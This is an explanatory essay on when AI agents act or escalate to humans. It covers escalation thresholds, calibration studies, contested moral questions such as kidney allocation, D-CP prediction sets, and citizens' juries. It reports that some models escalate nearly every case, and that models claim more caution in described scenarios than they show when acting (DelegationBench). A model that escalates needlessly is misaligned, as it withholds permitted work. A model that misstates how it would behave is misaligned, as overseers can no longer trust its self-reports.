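DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimises expected cost if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by ten points will escalate only when its true chance is below 65 per cent.

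The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for a weak model that can pass its work to a stronger one. If the stronger model is right with probability $q$, the threshold at the end of the task is $q - c_\ell/c_w$. The same algebra applies to human reviewers. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time lowers the threshold from 75 to 65 per cent, and a hurried one who is right 70 per cent of the time lowers it to 45 per cent. In a yes-or-no decision, a well-calibrated agent is always at least 50 per cent sure of the answer it picks, so the hurried reviewer would never be worth consulting.

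### How models behave

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice. The main tasks concerned loan applications, hotel cancellations, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model read a case, along with the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind. It predicted what had happened, saw its own prediction, and chose whether to act on it or escalate. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

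These thresholds ranged from 53 per cent to above 100 per cent. A threshold above 100 means that, on the researchers' fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, had thresholds of 53 and 91 per cent, so neither a model's maker nor its size is a good guide to its threshold. None of these thresholds is a mistake in itself, because the basic prompt didn't give any costs. But a company that replaced one of the two OpenAI models with the other could unintentionally make a large change to how much work reached its staff.

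The models were also overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 per cent. The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated when they removed the accuracy figure.

Telling a model that an error was four times as bad as escalating helped some models more than others. GPT-5-mini went from making the right choice 65 per cent of the time to 76 per cent, and to 87 per cent when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, barely improved until it had both this information and time to reason, which raised it to 79 per cent. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the arithmetic, and it chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it hadn't seen in training.

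This success depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the trained model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. Its choices were then right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time when an error was treated as four times as bad as escalating. The training had taught it to apply the formula but not to estimate its own accuracy, so a company would still have to measure that.

A model's answers about when it would escalate can also be misleading. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models everyday tasks such as deleting files and moving meetings. Every model checked with the user less often when it carried out a task than when it judged a description of the same action. One model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. A company should therefore test an agent on real tasks, because asking it what it would do is likely to overstate its caution.

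### When nobody agrees what an error is

In these experiments on escalation, a prediction was right if it matched a recorded outcome, such as a lender's decision on a loan. The donor question has no such record. If 60 per cent of people would give a kidney to the 25-year-old, that doesn't make a model that picks her 60 per cent likely to be right. It is also unclear how bad an error would be, because someone who thinks age shouldn't count sees an injustice in a choice that someone else thinks is correct.

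*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) shows how this affects content moderation, using 142,658 online comments and the share of human raters who called each one toxic. In the main example, the penalty is 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing an acceptable one, and 0.5 for a review. If half the raters call a comment toxic, the expected penalty is 2.5 for leaving it up and 0.5 for removing it, the same as for a review. Under this formula, consulting someone about a comment that divides people evenly therefore has no benefit. Yadav points out that an even split in people's values is different from a 50 per cent chance of error, and that a review may just move authority to a person without uncovering any truth.

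The cheap commercial model in this study was no less confident about comments that divided the raters. Across the whole set, the correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement was -0.04. Asking it six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, worked better. Its uncertainty on those questions correlated with disagreement at 0.60, but was hardly better than chance at identifying comments where an automatic decision would be a serious mistake. A platform would therefore need different signals to find contested posts and serious mistakes. The six-question method also failed on a separate set of hate speech, so each platform would have to test it on its own material.

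Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models are less confident when people disagree. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' confidence with disagreement among people rating politeness, and found no correlation stronger than 0.14. But *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports that three small models were less confident about educational assessments that had split human scorers. Their average confidence on the split cases was still between 77 and 98 per cent, so referring cases to a person only when confidence fell below 75 per cent would have caught few typical ones.

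Models seem less likely than people to treat a choice between kidney patients as undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same 14 pairs of imaginary patients. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while eight models did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, models used it much less than people did. Training four models on people's choices made them flip more often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

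DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju seem to have found the opposite. Given dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, six models escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the time. Models may hand over a decision more readily than they call it a tie, though the two studies mostly used different models. The high rates also don't prove that the models recognised the questions as contested. The models predicted people's choices correctly only 40 to 71 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to escalate under the ordinary formula.

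A model's confidence is therefore a poor test of whether to refer a contested question. Better tests are whether the question needs a single decision and whether anyone with authority has already made one.

### Sets of labels and the D-CP method

D-CP, a method from Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, is the closest technical parallel to choosing between a range and a referral. It gives a human expert a set of possible labels for some cases and passes other cases to the expert without any suggestions. The sets come from a technique called *conformal prediction*, which works like this for images:

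1. A model scores every possible label for an image. It might give "otter" 0.6 and "seal" 0.3.
2. Researchers take images whose correct labels they know, and find the cut-off score that the correct label reaches in, say, 90 per cent of them.
3. For a new image, the expert sees every label that reaches the cut-off. On average, about 90 per cent of these sets contain the correct label.

The sets of labels can be too large to be useful. On a collection with 100 categories, one model gave more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images. D-CP therefore learns during training which images to pass to the expert, and it recalculates the cut-off using only the images it keeps. The model is usually more certain about these images, so the correct labels score higher, the cut-off rises and the sets shrink. With one way of building the sets, passing 20 per cent of the images to the expert reduced the average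 set from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

A simpler approach would be to send the expert every case whose set is too large, and *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) tests a rule of that kind. Babbar and colleagues object that the expert may do poorly on those cases. Their method tries to send the expert images that the expert is more likely than the model to label correctly.

In an experiment with 60 people, those using D-CP labelled 76 per cent of images correctly, compared with 67 per cent for those who always saw a set of labels. The choice of images favoured D-CP, because the ordinary sets for the images it passed on all left out the correct label. When people saw those sets, they chose a wrong label from them 93 per cent of the time. Naming an animal is very different from forming a moral view, but the result suggests that readers may not look beyond a list that omits the best option.

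A set of labels resembles a range of answers, and passing on an image resembles a referral. The analogy fails at step 2, because nobody has a collection of contested questions with known correct answers. A developer could use the views that people hold instead, but a range guaranteed to include 90 per cent of people's views might exclude the same minority every time. Conformal prediction has a similar weakness even with images. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that its guarantee is an average, so its sets may miss the correct label much more often for some kinds of case than for others.

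A model that gives fifteen labels for one photograph can't tell what is in it, whereas a model that gives nine views about donor kidneys may be describing the debate accurately. A student can use all nine views, but even a question with only two answers may need referral if one answer will apply to everyone.

D-CP's expert gets an image because she is likely to label it correctly, but a jury can have a claim to decide a question even if its members aren't better than the model at moral reasoning. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) extends deferral to a choice among several experts. Choosing between a citizens' jury and an ethics committee is harder, because it depends partly on which of them has the right to decide.

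The analogy does hold for one weakness of prediction sets that Hullman and colleagues identify. A prediction set doesn't include a measure of how credible each label is, so the expert has to find her own way of choosing between them. A student given a bare list of views has the same problem.

### A break-even calculation

Referring a question to human deliberation takes a lot of effort once, while laying out a range of answers takes a little each time someone asks. The calculation below illustrates the comparison, using mostly made-up numbers.

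Referral costs $F$ once, plus $d$ per day for each of $w$ people who wait $t$ days for the ruling. A range costs $r$ in effort for each of the $n$ people who ask, plus a further $s$ for each of them if they needed a common rule and didn't get one. Referral is cheaper when

$$F + wdt < n(r+s)$$

The average citizens' jury in the OECD's figures cost €66,579 and met over about five weeks, so let $F$ be €66,579 and $t$ be 35. Suppose that 1,000 people wait, that each day costs each of them €1, and that 100,000 people ask. The break-even value is then

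$$r+s = \frac{66{,}579 + 1{,}000 \times 1 \times 35}{100{,}000} = \frac{101{,}579}{100{,}000} \approx €1.02$$

At €15 an hour, €1.02 is about four minutes of a person's time. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions, though:

| Assumptions | Break-even value of $r+s$ |
|---|---|
| As above | €1.02 |
| The wait includes 12 weeks of preparation | €1.86 |
| A citizens' assembly at €1.8 million, with the same wait | €18.35 |
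| A jury, but only 1,000 people ask | €101.58 |

The student and her classmate can each keep their own opinion, so a common rule would not benefit them, and $s$ is zero for personal choices like theirs. If a range takes two minutes to read, $r$ is about 50 cents. At that rate, 100,000 ranges cost €50,000, which makes the range cheaper than the jury.

This calculation is useful only when people need a common rule. With a million students, it would favour the jury, because the ranges would cost €500,000, but choosing the jury would be a mistake. A student who wants to form her own opinion would still have to read the jury's reasons and compare them with the alternatives, so referral wouldn't save her that effort, and she probably wants to do some of that thinking anyway.

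The transplant programme does need a rule. If it expects the rule to govern 10,000 kidneys, and each kidney counts as one occasion on which someone asks, the break-even value is about €10 per kidney. Without a rule, doctors would have to argue about age and waiting time whenever a kidney arrived, and even a short meeting would cost more than €10 in staff time.

The cost of waiting is harder to estimate. Patients still receive kidneys while the jury meets, because the programme can keep using its old rule. The delay harms patients who would do better under the new rule and helps those who would do worse. €1 a day is an absurd figure for someone who dies in those five weeks, and any other figure would be contested too.

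The calculation leaves out legitimacy. On cost alone, letting the model choose the rule would be better than giving a range of answers or referring the question, but the model's developer has no authority over the patients. A programme that already has authority can use the calculation to judge whether a jury is worth its cost. The calculation also leaves out whether the jury's rule is good and whether the programme will adopt it.

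### Combining the two

Combining a range with a referral can offset some of the weaknesses of each. In the simplest combination, the model describes the range of main views while the jury meets, notes that a ruling is pending, and explains which rule applies until then.

The weak point of this design is that models may do worst on the questions that most need it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's judgments on dilemmas where most people agreed, but missed much of the variety in those judgments where people disagreed. Prompting the models to consider more values narrowed the gap substantially. If both sides have already checked the jury's briefing, the model should probably take its range of views from the briefing.

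Deliberators could also decide which views the model presents. A developer might give a panel the model's lists of views on 50 contested questions and ask which views are missing and which don't belong. At the average price of a jury, this would cost about €1,330 per question. The model could use its existing lists until the panel finished, so nobody would have to wait for an answer. The panel wouldn't settle any of the questions, but users would have better grounds for trusting the lists.

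Such a panel would need help to find unusual views. A randomly selected panel of 34 people has about a 71 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one per cent of the population. The developer should invite written objections from people outside the panel. It could also let a few panel members add a view but require a large majority to remove one, since readers are less likely to notice a missing view than a weak one.

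Emergencies need a different arrangement, because a jury can't meet in time. For the governance of AI, Xiyue (2026) proposes in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens' assemblies state what society values and how much risk it will accept. They would also agree in advance on limits to what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards judge whether the officials acted legitimately. They would not diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.

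For the transplant programme, a jury might decide in advance that if a pandemic closed half the transplant centres, officials could suspend the normal waiting-list order for 30 days but couldn't exclude anyone because of age. Another panel would later check whether officials had followed these rules.

This division of work is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the tasks overlap more than the proposal suggests. Whether an event is serious enough to count as an emergency depends partly on how much risk people will accept, so the assembly should help define the trigger as well as the limits. A panel that reviews officials' conduct may also need some of the sensitive information that Xiyue would keep out of the diagnosis. Perhaps a few members could see it under a duty of secrecy, but everyone else would have to trust them.

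Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that an in-person global assembly would be right if there were a few years to spare, but recommends starting with an online public consultation because there may not be. An organisation could do both, using a quick consultation to set a temporary rule and a slower assembly to replace it. The temporary rule should have an expiry date, because otherwise the people who benefit from it will have a reason to delay the assembly.

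The last option is to refer whole classes of questions. A hospital could instruct its AI system to send any question about priority between patients to the ethics committee unless the committee has already ruled on it. The system then wouldn't have to detect contested questions itself, which models seem to do unreliably. In DelegationBench, three models were uneven at judging when to ask but followed explicit written rules with 97.3 to 100 per cent accuracy. Those rules concerned permission to act, and many of the cases were synthetic, so a hospital would need to test its own rules.

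Someone still has to choose the classes. Yadav's six-question method, where it works, might help a platform find them, but it would find disagreements only among the people who did the rating, and different posts may divide other communities.

### The two people asking about donor kidneys

The student should get a range of answers straight away, whether the model is 60 or 95 per cent confident in its own view. If a panel has reviewed the list of views, the model can use that list. If a jury somewhere has ruled on the question, the model can tell her what the jury decided and why. The ruling is useful to her, but she doesn't have to agree with it.

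The model may be unable to tell whether the user is the student or someone from the transplant programme. It can ask, "Will other people have to follow this decision?", which takes a few seconds. To avoid interrupting the user, it can instead give the range of views and add that anyone setting a policy will need a decision from the body responsible for it.

If the answer is yes, the model should first check whether the programme already has a valid rule, which it can then apply. If not, it can show how each view would change the waiting list, help draft workable options, and recommend that the programme refer the general question to a jury or committee with the authority to settle it. The old rule stays in force until that body decides.

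The escalation threshold becomes useful again once the programme has adopted a rule, because people then agree on what counts as an error. Suppose waiting time decides who gets a particular kidney, and the agent is 70 per cent sure from a messy record that a patient started dialysis in 2024 rather than 2025. If an error is four times as bad as an unnecessary review, the agent should ask a person to check. But if the patient is a 68-year-old raising three grandchildren and the rule gives no weight to dependants, the agent could be certain of every fact and the rule might still seem unfair. The agent should then tell the body that made the rule, which can decide whether to reconsider it.
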